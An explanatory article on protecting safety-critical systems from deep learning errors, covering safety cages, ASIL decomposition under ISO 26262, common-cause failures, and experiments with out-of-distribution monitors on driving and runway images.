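# Safety cages and redundancy for deep learning components in safety-critical systems

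## Why does a deep learning component need protection from the system around it?

A safety-critical system is a machine or installation whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Over roughly the past decade, engineers have begun to build deep neural networks into such systems, mostly to interpret data from cameras and other sensors. A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Safety engineers developed their methods for conventional, rule-based programs, and many of those methods work poorly on neural networks. Safety cages and redundancy are two ways to design the rest of the system so that a wrong output from the network need not cause an accident.

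### Components and contracts

Engineers build large systems from components, which are parts with a defined boundary that a team can develop, replace and check separately. The book chapter *What are Software Components?* describes computer scientist Clemens Szyperski's definition of a software component as the most widely adopted: "a unit of composition with contractually specified interfaces and explicit context dependencies only". The interface lists the services a component offers and the data that go in and come out. Other software interacts with the component only through this interface, and the developer must declare anything else the component needs from its surroundings.

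A contract sets obligations on both sides of the interface. *Volume II: Technical Concepts of Component-Based Software Engineering* (Bachman, Bass and colleagues, 2000) adapts Szyperski's example of a directory component that looks up files by name. The calling program must supply a non-empty name, and the component must return the file with that name, or an empty result if no such file exists. *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems* (Cimatti and Tonetta) defines a contract more generally as a set of assumptions, which the component's environment must satisfy, and guarantees, which the component satisfies in response.

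If every part has a contract, an engineer can predict how the assembled system will behave without opening the parts. Bachman and colleagues regard such prediction as the central aim of component-based engineering, but they note that it is weakened by ordinary interface descriptions, which cover service names and data types but omit properties such as speed and accuracy that other developers may come to rely on anyway. A pedestrian detector's interface is easy to describe as an image going in and a list of labelled boxes coming out, but safety depends almost entirely on the detector's accuracy, which that description omits.

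### Hazards, safety integrity levels and safe states

One example is automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that manufacturers have met a pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the country.

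A hazard is a potential source of harm, and emergency braking has at least two. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for no reason and be hit by the car behind. The risk from each depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Since no system is free of risk, the US National Academies' *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) defines safety as the condition in which risk is below the level that society tolerates. A safety function is a task that the system performs to keep the risk down, in this case recognising a person in the car's path and braking in time.

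A safety function's safety integrity level determines how carefully a team must develop it. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. The National Academies suggest traffic lights at a junction as a candidate for level 1 and fly-by-wire flight control for level 4. The automotive standard, ISO 26262, has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D (strictest). A team determines the ASIL by rating how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard matters, how well the driver could still control the outcome, and how bad the injuries could be. Functions that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

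The system also needs a safe state to enter when a fault appears, meaning a condition in which it no longer poses an unacceptable risk. For emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver, switching the function off and lighting a warning lamp may be enough, because the driver can still brake. Other functions cannot simply be switched off. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* gives the example of a car's ordinary brakes, which have to degrade slowly while the driver finds a place to pull over. A driverless car cannot simply switch off its pedestrian detector either, since nobody else is watching the road. In every case, something must first detect the fault, which is fairly simple for a broken wire but much harder when the detector outputs a plausible but wrong list of bounding boxes.

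### Why the contract breaks down

To train a pedestrian detector, engineers collect many images, and people draw a box around every pedestrian in them. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program runs the images through the network and computes a "loss", a single number that grows with every missed person, wrong label and misplaced box. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times. Afterwards engineers typically freeze the weights and install the network in the car, where it computes boxes for new images and gives each box a confidence score. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct boxes on new images from the road.

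A person can easily understand the instruction "detect every pedestrian," but nobody knows how to turn it into a rule about pixel values. The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a later chapter of the same report, concludes that the training data have to serve as the specification. That specification is always incomplete because no team can collect every possible input. Engineers must assume that the network's response varies smoothly between the training examples, but sometimes it does not. In one demonstration, a change too small for people to see caused AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, to label a school bus as an ostrich.

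The assumption side of the contract is no easier to write than the guarantee, because it would have to state which images are similar enough to the training data for the network to be reliable. Images have so many pixels that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so "covered by the training data" has no obvious definition.

The usual software checks reveal little about how a deep network will behave. Under ISO 26262, developers inspect source code and measure how much of it their tests have run. But a network's code is mostly a general routine for multiplying and adding, and its behaviour depends on hundreds of millions of weights, which no reviewer can read like a program. A reviewer may find no mistake in the code, and one test image may run nearly all of it, but this would not show whether the detector will miss a cyclist at dusk. In *Safely Entering the Deep*,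 Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) therefore judged code review and exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable to deep networks. Mathematical proof helps a little. Researchers can prove for some networks that certain small changes to the pixels leave the answer unaltered, but according to the National Academies, these methods cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

That leaves testing on sample data, and a network can pass such tests for the wrong reason. The National Academies cite a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but turned out to rely on snow in the background.

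Discarding answers with low confidence scores does not reliably filter out unfamiliar inputs. Designers who do this often assume that confidence is lowest near the boundary between two classes, where an image could belong to either. Borg and colleagues, summarising work by Kush Varshney, point out that this assumption is unreliable in regions where the network had few training examples. An unfamiliar input can fall far from any boundary and receive a high score on very little evidence, so a rule that rejects only low scores will accept it. Engineers can calibrate the scores so that answers with a score of 0.99 are right 99% of the time, but the calibration holds only as long as the images on the road resemble those used for calibration.

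Deep learning components also have far higher error rates than safety engineers expect of critical systems. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the National Academies describe an error rate of 5% as excellent. For the most critical systems, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues) gives a target of about 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour of operation, or one in roughly 114,000 years. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts errors per image and the other failures per hour, and an emergency braking system gets many images of the same pedestrian. Those extra images help only if the errors vary from one image to the next, and some errors persist for as long as the same person is in view.

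### Three causes of failure

Safety standards have long dealt with two causes of failure. Random hardware faults occur unpredictably, as when a bit in a computer's memory flips, and engineers guard against them with error-detecting memory or duplicate hardware. Systematic faults are mistakes that people or their tools make during development, such as a wrong sign in the braking software. Every copy of the product contains the same mistake, so engineers rely on a disciplined process of specification, review and testing.

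A deep learning component adds a cause of failure that neither defence addresses. Even when the hardware is sound and the software does exactly what its developers built it to do, the network may not be capable of handling its input correctly. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. Other kinds of systems can have it too, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. With deep learning it is routine, because every trained network gets some inputs wrong. Running the same network on a second computer does not help, because the same weights applied to the same image produce the same mistake.

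*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) gives an idea of what such a failure looks like. On a test track, the researchers drove three 2023 production cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing in the dark, and varied its clothing and the street lighting over 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. With 20 lux of street lighting, the level that US authorities recommend for crosswalks, the Mazda slowed by 84% on average when the mannequin wore black. When the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person, neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed down, whatever the street lighting.

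Kidd and Spivey tested finished cars from the outside, so they could not say why the strips had this effect. They left open whether the fault lay in the sensors or in overly brittle detection software, and they did not establish that the cars used deep networks. Three models are also too few to support conclusions about the market. The trials do show a failure that recurs whenever the same kind of input does, with no sign of a malfunction. Ordinary approval testing can easily miss such a failure. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the CR-V had already earned the grade "advanced" in the institute's standard night-time test, which uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers.

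This is still a problem. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator proposed giving manufacturers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its stricter rules for emergency braking. The regulator's head explained that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars Until 2031*).

### How engineers came to see the problem

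Car makers recognised the mismatch between networks and safety standards fairly early. In a Swedish project called SMILE, Borg and colleagues held six workshops with automotive specialists, including engineers from Volvo, which centred on a camera that detects animals on the road. Participants wanted the detector to avoid both missed detections, which risk a collision, and false alarms, which risk needless braking and a crash from behind, even in rain, at dusk and in glare. They could not say how to fit such a detector into ISO 26262. They left open whether a team might treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's numerical targets for hardware. The reflective strips suggest that the analogy is poor, because hardware faults strike different cars at different times, while a weakness in a network affects every car that carries it as soon as the input that exposes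 it appears.

The project also surveyed practitioners in July and August 2017, and 49 answered, most of them from the automotive and aerospace industries. Twenty-nine (59%) reported that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning. Only 10 (20%) thought their organisation was well prepared for the time when such work would be common. The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The percentages therefore reflect what one group of safety engineers thought in 2017 and are a poor estimate for the industry as a whole. One aerospace manager concluded that a classifier's mistake is a hazard and that the rest of the system has to be able to handle it.

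Eight years later the National Academies reached much the same conclusion. They found that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because training favours common cases over rare ones and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Machine learning researchers and safety engineers, they found, still have different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact. They call for better components, with accuracy verified across the system's intended operating conditions, but accept that perception built on machine learning will never be perfect and that designers must plan for its errors.

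Serban argues for doing that planning in the system's architecture. Many kinds of engineer can help decide how much uncertainty a system can tolerate and where to contain it, but only specialists can work on the inside of a network. The architecture cannot make the network more accurate, but it can determine what happens after a wrong answer. Two patterns serve this purpose. A safety cage is a mechanism around the component that monitors it and blocks, limits or replaces its output when a safety condition no longer holds. The SMILE workshops discussed a cage that would watch for unfamiliar input. Redundancy means using two or more components for one function, so that the failure of one does not necessarily cause the system to fail.

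## What is a safety cage, and when can it take over a safety requirement?

The safety cage predates the use of deep networks in cars. Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) proposed it in *Safe automotive software* for driver assistance systems whose software was so complex that certifying it under the forthcoming ISO 26262 could prove impossible. Borg and colleagues describe the proposed cage as an independent mechanism that continuously monitors sensor input and distinguishes a valid area of operation, which counts as safe, from an invalid area, which can lead to a hazard. When the vehicle function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage starts a safe action, such as an emergency stop or a switch to a simpler mode of operation.

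For a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, the valid area could be every combination of speed and gap from which the car can still stop in time. Checking this takes a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the cruise control arrived at its commands. The part of the cage that does the checking is the monitor, and the simpler function or manoeuvre that takes over is the fallback. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommended the same division of labour for self-driving cars. They thought that certifying the complex algorithms themselves remained a significant challenge, but that engineers could arrange the system so that existing software safety methods would apply.

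Participants in the SMILE workshops had to adapt the idea because an animal detector outputs a list of bounding boxes, and the car has no correct list to compare it with. They set the boundary on the network's input instead of the vehicle's state. Their monitor would check whether each image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the cage would switch control to a "safe-track", a fallback without machine learning that engineers can develop by traditional methods.

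The SMILE cage offers a weaker guarantee than the cruise control's because its monitor detects unfamiliar scenes, where the network is more likely to be wrong, instead of measuring the danger itself. The network can still misread a familiar scene or handle an unfamiliar one correctly. According to *SMILE II*, a project summary from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, a follow-up project had demonstrated two such cages in a driving simulator by September 2019. They ran on a desktop computer with a graphics processor, and the team still had to move them to automotive hardware.

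### Where a cage can look

A monitor can examine the network's input, its internal calculations or its output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides input monitoring further. One kind checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intended it to work, and can often use other sensors and fixed rules to do so. Another kind compares the image with the training images. The paper puts internal and output monitors in a single category because both depend on how the network has processed the image.

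They tried one monitor of each category on a small network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a standard approach cone. The second measured four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training set. The third compared numbers from the network's last internal layer with the ranges from correct detections. On 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from its training data, the network without a monitor made an error on 20%.

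| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all images rejected although the network was right |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 16% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15% |
| Internal values | 20% | 7% |
| All three | 48% | 31% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them helped. Together they still missed about half of the errors, and the system lost nearly a third of all images to false alarms. The monitors were deliberately simple, chosen to illustrate the categories, but Dario and colleagues concluded that the loss of availability was still too great for safety-critical use.

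A further test showed why the monitor's position matters. With heavy random noise added to the images, the network failed on 82% of them. The image monitor rejected every image, but the internal monitor caught only about 6% of the errors because the noise disturbed the internal values that monitor relied on.

Output monitors work best when simple software can check a property of the output. For example, software can calculate whether a car's planned path runs into a known obstacle. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) requires such a monitor to block every output that could lead to an unsafe state. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) places monitors at two positions in one design for automated vehicles. A "function monitor" checks whether the vehicle's behaviour is correct and safe, and an "anomaly monitor" looks for scenes that development and testing did not cover.

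A monitor can also check the state of the whole machine instead of the network, as the cruise control's monitor does. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, point out that this restricts the network the least. An odd command triggers the cage only if it brings the machine close to danger. The drawback is that the cage intervenes at the last possible moment.

### How engineers split a safety requirement

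A cage is attractive under ISO 26262 because a team can use a procedure called ASIL decomposition to divide one strict requirement between two components. The rules are in Part 9 of the standard (second edition, ISO 2018). *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, a post on FS Micro's Japanese functional safety blog, gives a simple example in which a certain car feature must never switch on while the car is moving.

The team starts with a requirement at level D, the strictest, that the microcontroller, a small computer, must not send the "on" signal during driving. It then writes two redundant versions of this requirement, each sufficient by itself. It assigns one to the microcontroller and the other to a separate electronic circuit, which cuts the signal whenever the car moves. The team must then show that the microcontroller and the circuit are independent, meaning neither can make the other fail and no single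 cause can make both fail.

The team can assign new levels only after that. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists the permitted splits in its manual. A level D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM, where QM stands for ordinary quality management. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so the last split reads D(D) and QM(D). In the example, the circuit takes D(D) and the microcontroller takes QM(D), and the company can keep using its existing software. Heckemann's cage uses the same split, with the complex function under ordinary quality rules and the comparatively simple cage at the higher level.

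The split works only if the cage could meet the whole requirement alone. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, states that QM software still follows a well-defined development process but must not perform safety-related functions. A network can therefore be QM only for hazards that the cage fully controls. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) adds that both requirements keep the original level if the team cannot place them in sufficiently independent parts of the system.

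*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on participation in drafting the standard, reports that engineers sometimes use decomposition in ways that are not fully consistent with its intent. Decomposition concerns systematic faults and does not relax the hardware requirements for random faults. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component, responsible for a level D function, with a monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level such as B and a verified way to reach a safe state. However, if the monitor meets only level B, the permitted splits require the network to meet level B as well, and developers have no accepted way to show that a deep network does.

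A high integrity level does not guarantee that a cage catches many of the network's errors. A level D cage specified to reject dark images will do so very dependably, but it will still pass a bright image in which the network has missed a cyclist.

### What the cage must be able to do

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) state the most demanding condition in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. The monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, meaning every distinct way it can go wrong. Otherwise, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements.

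Emergency braking shows how hard it can be for a cage to take over a safety requirement. To prevent needless braking, a cage could block any hard braking that a simple radar check does not confirm. This cage would not help when the network misses a pedestrian, because there would be no braking command to block. It could even make that hazard worse by blocking the brakes when the network detects a pedestrian that the radar misses. To catch the pedestrians the network misses, the cage would have to detect pedestrians itself.

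The cage must also be independent of the network. If both use the same camera, glare can cause the network to miss a person and prevent the monitor from detecting the error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Sharing a computer or power supply creates a similar risk. Winther and Fredriksen add that the network and the monitor must not be able to prevent the fallback from working.

The time available to react also limits when a cage can take over a safety requirement. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking. If the cage takes half a second to decide, the car travels another 7 metres before braking. It would then hit a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, whom it would have avoided by braking immediately. A monitor on a large tank that fills over several hours has far more time to decide.

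Finally, the fallback must be able to reach a safe state from wherever the network has left the system. When a company puts a network in charge and keeps its old controller as the fallback, the controller's good record is not enough to show this, because it earned that record while in control all the time and now takes over only when the system is already close to danger. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also warn that the cage's checks and remedial actions add complexity and can introduce hazards of their own.

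How much a cage reduces risk depends heavily on its independence from the network. Suppose that a network gives a hazardous output once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system needs the function. In a million demands it gives 100 hazardous outputs, and a cage that catches 99% of them leaves one.

Now suppose that half of the network's failures share a cause that also disables the cage. The cage misses all 50 of those and 1% of the other 50, which leaves about 50 hazardous outputs in a million demands. In general, if the network fails with probability p, a fraction s of its failures also disables the cage, and the cage catches a fraction c of the rest, the remaining probability is

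p × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)].

Improving the cage's performance on the other failures hardly helps here, because catching all of them would still leave 50 in a million. Even a shared fraction of 1% raises the result from one in a million to about two.

These figures are also hard to verify. A team would need about a million realistic demands to observe 100 failures of this network, and a cage that worked as claimed would miss about one of them. The team could gather failures faster by creating them artificially, but the measured 99% would then apply only to failures the engineers had thought of.

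### A cage around a battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues applied the pattern to the state of charge of an electric car's battery, a percentage of its capacity and a much simpler quantity than a camera image. Conventional software estimates it from the current that has flowed in and out, the resting voltage and models of the battery's chemistry. A neural network may handle the battery's complicated behaviour better. But if its estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. In extreme cases this leads to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. The researchers regarded gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard.

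Their monitor contains no AI. It reads voltage and temperature, and it can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway. It can be much simpler than the network because it does not need to know the exact charge. But it covers only some of the failure modes. The researchers assigned the safety measures that ISO 26262 lists for sensors to the monitor or to the network. They left part of the responsibility for estimates that stick at a plausible value, drift by a constant amount or oscillate with the network. For that part they used ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles.

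They then tested how the network, which other researchers had trained, reacts to faulty input. The network calculates each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, each stored as a 64-bit number. In each test, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery and compared the estimates with those from intact data. They tested 62 of the 64 bit positions for all three inputs.

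Some of these faults caused large errors. Faults in the voltage reading affected the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. The size of the disturbance did not reliably predict its effect. Bits fixed at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the estimates least. The effect also depended on the battery's charge. One voltage fault made a significant difference only below about 44% charge, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it.

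The results support checking the network's inputs, but they do not show that the cage works, because Skoglund and colleagues left the evaluation of the monitor to future work. The test data also covered only discharging, although overcharging is more dangerous. The tests used stuck bits, which are hardware faults, so they provide little evidence about errors the network makes when its readings are correct. Voltage faults distorted the estimate most, and voltage is also one of the two quantities the monitor uses. If the monitor and the network take it from the same sensor, one fault could both distort the estimate and weaken the check.

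### Can the architecture make the network uncritical?

Winther and Fredriksen think that engineers too often try to make the AI itself safe when they could use it safely instead. Companies usually want AI for better performance, and older technology can often handle safety separately. In their example of a car, AI can run the adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings because a separate collision avoidance function keeps the car safe. That function could combine simple rules with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lane keeping could rely on sensors on the car that detect a cable in the road.

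Their preferred case is a plant that already has an independent safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A company could put a network in control of normal operation and keep the old controller as a fallback. A poor decision by the network might then cause an unnecessary shutdown, which is a reliability problem, not a safety problem. The company would have to show only that the new parts cannot interfere with the safety function. Since this argument treats the network as a black box, the network could even keep learning while in use.

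Without an independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller must together keep the system safe. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable in many cases, if the process changes slowly enough for the switch to the old controller to happen in time.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that a safety cage can take over the safety requirement in some systems. A drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to check its position and conventional guidance to turn it back. They call such a system "assuredly guarded". Designers can sometimes change the task so that a system qualifies, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own isolated track instead of sending it into traffic.

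In a self-driving car on an ordinary road, conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from machine learning. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the check will approve a path that hits them. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "unassuredly guarded" when its guard depends on AI in this way.

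Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that simple collision avoidance of the kind that Winther and Fredriksen suggest is enough. Forward collisions are only one of many dangers, and a US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. A more sensitive guard could catch more dangers, but it would also brake abruptly and needlessly more often. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the counterargument that last-second responses come down to braking or swerving however an accident begins, so a simple guard might suffice if engineers could show that it always chooses correctly.

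The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, such as in autonomous driving. Their argument is convincing where a simple instrument can measure the dangerous condition directly, such as a drone's position or a battery's temperature. It is much weaker for perception, where the network has to meet part of the safety requirement. The earlier calculation indicates how large that part can be. If the system may produce one hazardous output in a million demands, a cage that catches 99% of all failures allows the network to fail once in 10,000 demands. If half of the network's failures also disable the cage, the network may fail only about twice in a million.

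## How well can a cage recognise inputs the network was not trained for?

The 99% catch rate in that calculation was an assumption. In a cage of the SMILE type, the catch rate depends on how well the monitor recognises out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike the training data. Most detectors compute an anomaly score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

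A team can set the threshold using familiar images held out of training. If 95% of these images score below the threshold, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images the detector will catch is harder to predict, because the team does not know what those images will look like.

### Four ways to compute the score

The cheapest detector uses the network's own top confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number x for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

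pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The anomaly score is 1 minus the top confidence, which is the largest softmax share. With outputs of 4, 1 and 0, the top confidence is 0.94, so the score is 0.06. The top confidence can be high even for unfamiliar inputs. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a top confidence above 0.95. Dividing the outputs by a constant before applying softmax lowers the top confidence. A constant of 3 lowers the 0.94 in the first example to 0.61, and with this constant a suitable threshold removed much of the clothing while keeping most digits. A detector called ODIN combines this step with a tiny change to the image that raises the top confidence, on the theory that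 the increase is larger for familiar images.

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the score for how unfamiliar the image is. This detector needs no access to the network it protects. Engineers later used one in SMIRK, a demonstrator for pedestrian emergency braking.

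The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal values, or features, lie from those of the training images. For each class, engineers compute the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The distance of a new feature vector z is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)].

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An image in which both are 2 above average has a distance of about 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is about 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

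Activation-pattern monitors record which neurons, the network's individual computing units, are active. Engineers choose a layer near the output and write 1 for each neuron whose value is above zero and 0 for the others. They store every pattern that occurs in training, and the monitor raises an alarm when an input produces a pattern that isn't stored. Forty neurons allow about a trillion patterns, far more than any training set contains, so engineers often let the monitor accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. A simpler variant stores only each neuron's lowest and highest values in training. The internal monitor in the runway experiment used this variant.

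### How to measure a detector

The true alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

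AUROC has two drawbacks for safety work. It averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, and it does not measure whether the network's answers were right. The risk-coverage curve addresses the second problem. An engineer gradually tightens the threshold and records the share of inputs the monitor still accepts (coverage) and the network's error rate on those inputs (risk). If the monitor is useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks, because the monitor rejects the network's errors first.

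### Henriksson's experiments

Jens Henriksson tested such monitors in a series of studies, partly within the SMILE II project. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) began with a VGG16 network that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 91.9% accuracy. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A monitor using the network's top confidence reached an AUROC of 0.857, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it caught only 28% of the unfamiliar images. On an equal mix of the two collections, it had to reject 77% of all images to restore the original accuracy. Some errors remained even among the images with the lowest anomaly scores.

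Henriksson and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on simulated images of a sunny highway. The autoencoder perfectly separated these images from images of the same highway in fog and from images of city streets, with an AUROC of 1 in both cases. The test was easy because the familiar images all showed one kind of road in one kind of weather. They also questioned how much safety a team gains by using one deep learning component to supervise another. An autoencoder is itself a deep network, so a team would struggle to develop it to a high integrity level.

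*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared three monitors, top confidence, ODIN and OpenMax, on four networks trained on CIFAR-10. With thresholds set to catch 95% of Tiny ImageNet images, the monitors also rejected 46% to 72% of CIFAR-10 images. This test is somewhat unfair to the monitors because the two datasets share some classes. Photographs of house numbers were often easier to detect, and the best combination of network and monitor rejected 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Judged by false alarms, random noise was the easiest case for three of the four networks, and one combination detected it almost perfectly. On VGG16, however, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.06, far worse than chance, because noise produced larger values in the network than real photographs did.

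The researchers also saved each network after every tenth round of training and tested the monitors on every version. A monitor's AUROC could differ by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on the house numbers between versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A team that retrains its network therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the accuracy has hardly changed.

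The series then moved to real roads with *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024). The study tested a monitor on three networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. The monitor computed the Mahalanobis distance of each pixel from the network's class outputs and rejected pixels that were too far away. For each class, the researchers divided the number of pixels correctly assigned to it by the number that were assigned to it, belonged to it, or both, and defined risk as 1 minus this fraction. They set a hypothetical requirement that the monitor keep at least half of the pixels at a risk of no more than 15%.

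| Test images | Risk without monitor | AUROC | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, images not used in training | 18–20% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 25–29% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 31–47% | 0.61–0.69 | under 1% to 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43–53% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43–58% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

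The ranges cover the three networks. The monitor worked best where the networks made the fewest errors, and on the American and Israeli roads it could meet the risk limit only by discarding nearly the whole image. With one of the networks, a stricter threshold raised the risk on several collections, because the monitor removed correct pixels before wrong ones. The results are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers adjusted the range of thresholds to each image, which a moving car could not do. However, some of the apparent errors may reflect differences in camera position and labelling rules between the collections.

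### Results from 2026

Newer tests also show that detection depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. In addition to the runway tests described earlier, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, to their 2,212 images. In the heaviest fog, the network failed on 29% of the images. The monitor that checks brightness, saturation and similar properties caught 96% of these errors, but it also rejected nearly every image that the network had handled correctly. Under the lightest random noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of all images, although the network was right on 68% of them. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39% of the images and the monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. A claim that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs therefore means little without a description of those inputs.

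*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) applies eight detectors to nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated task in which a trained program lands a spacecraft. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect. A detector that measures how common the craft's current state is in normal operation did best at detecting a stuck actuator. A different detector did best when the craft's dynamics changed, but for these changes the benchmark found a trade-off between detection performance and delay.

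### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms would be real. At 10 frames a second, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, and a car that braked each time would be undrivable.

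For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At 10 frames a second, that would still produce a false alarm roughly every 100 seconds. The false alarm rates of 46–72% that Henriksson's monitors had on Tiny ImageNet would produce about five to seven every second.

One remedy is to average the score over several frames. If the random part of the score is independent from frame to frame, averaging n frames shrinks its spread by a factor of √n. Suppose also that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow bell curves of equal width. By averaging four frames, the detector in the example would then reach a true alarm rate of 99.95% and a false alarm rate of 0.05%. About two thirds of its alarms would be real, and a false alarm would occur about every 200 seconds.

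Averaging adds delay because the average still includes familiar frames just after the scene changes. It takes three more frames, or 0.3 seconds, before all four frames in the average are unfamiliar. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, which is more than the 3 metres it had to spare in the earlier example with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead.

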